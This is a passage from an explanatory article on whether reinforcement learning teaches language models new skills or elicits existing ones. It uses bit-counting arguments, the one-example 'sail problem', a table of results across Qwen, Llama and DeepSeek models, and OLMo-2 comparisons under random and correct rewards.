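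The paper proposes counting bits instead. The count is the sum of the model's losses on each example just before it trains on that example, minus the total loss the finished model would have on the same examples. If every answer is a yes or no, and an untrained model's loss is one bit per answer, a model that learns the task after ten examples has absorbed about ten bits, while one that needs ten thousand examples has absorbed up to ten thousand bits. A small total suggests that the model already had most of what it needed.

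In the sail problem, the untrained model gave the answer 12.8 in 6.3 per cent of its attempts. By a similar count, learning that this is the expected answer takes $\log_2(1/0.063)$, or about four bits. Millions of rewards for matching that answer can't supply more information about the answer key than the key contains. The answer key can't have taught the model algebra, but practice can still make existing knowledge easier to use, as with the family relations in the rewriting experiments, so four bits isn't a limit on improvement.

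The two accounts predict different results when models with different pretraining are trained on the same data. If the data teaches a skill, models that lack the skill but have the necessary background should all improve at it, and those with the most left to learn should tend to gain most. If the data elicits a behaviour, the gain should depend on whether the model already has that behaviour and how useful it is. The same data could then help one model a lot and another not at all, even if they start with equal scores.

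The results of Wang and colleagues look much more like eliciting. These are the averages over the same six tests:

| Model | Before (%) | Sail problem (%) | 1,209 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |

The first two models started level, but one gained 17.4 points from the sail problem and the other gained 1.5. The Llama model also gained little from the full set. The last two models gained clearly more from 1,209 problems than from one, so a single problem isn't generally a substitute for a larger set. Single examples also vary in how narrow they are. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one maths problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem built to combine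 several subjects worked better than natural ones.

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides pretraining, so Mao and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison. They took two versions of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more selective data. They trained both on the same recorded attempts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each, so any difference in gains must come from the models. With attempts written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With attempts written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later one gained 13.7.

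Learning requires background knowledge, so unequal gains between models don't prove that the training taught nothing. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo versions that both solved 3.5 per cent of the problems before training. Training with correct rewards raised one to 8.5 per cent and the other to 55 per cent in their best runs. The second version may have had a hidden ability to solve such problems, or only enough arithmetic to learn how. Its scores before and after training can't distinguish between these explanations.
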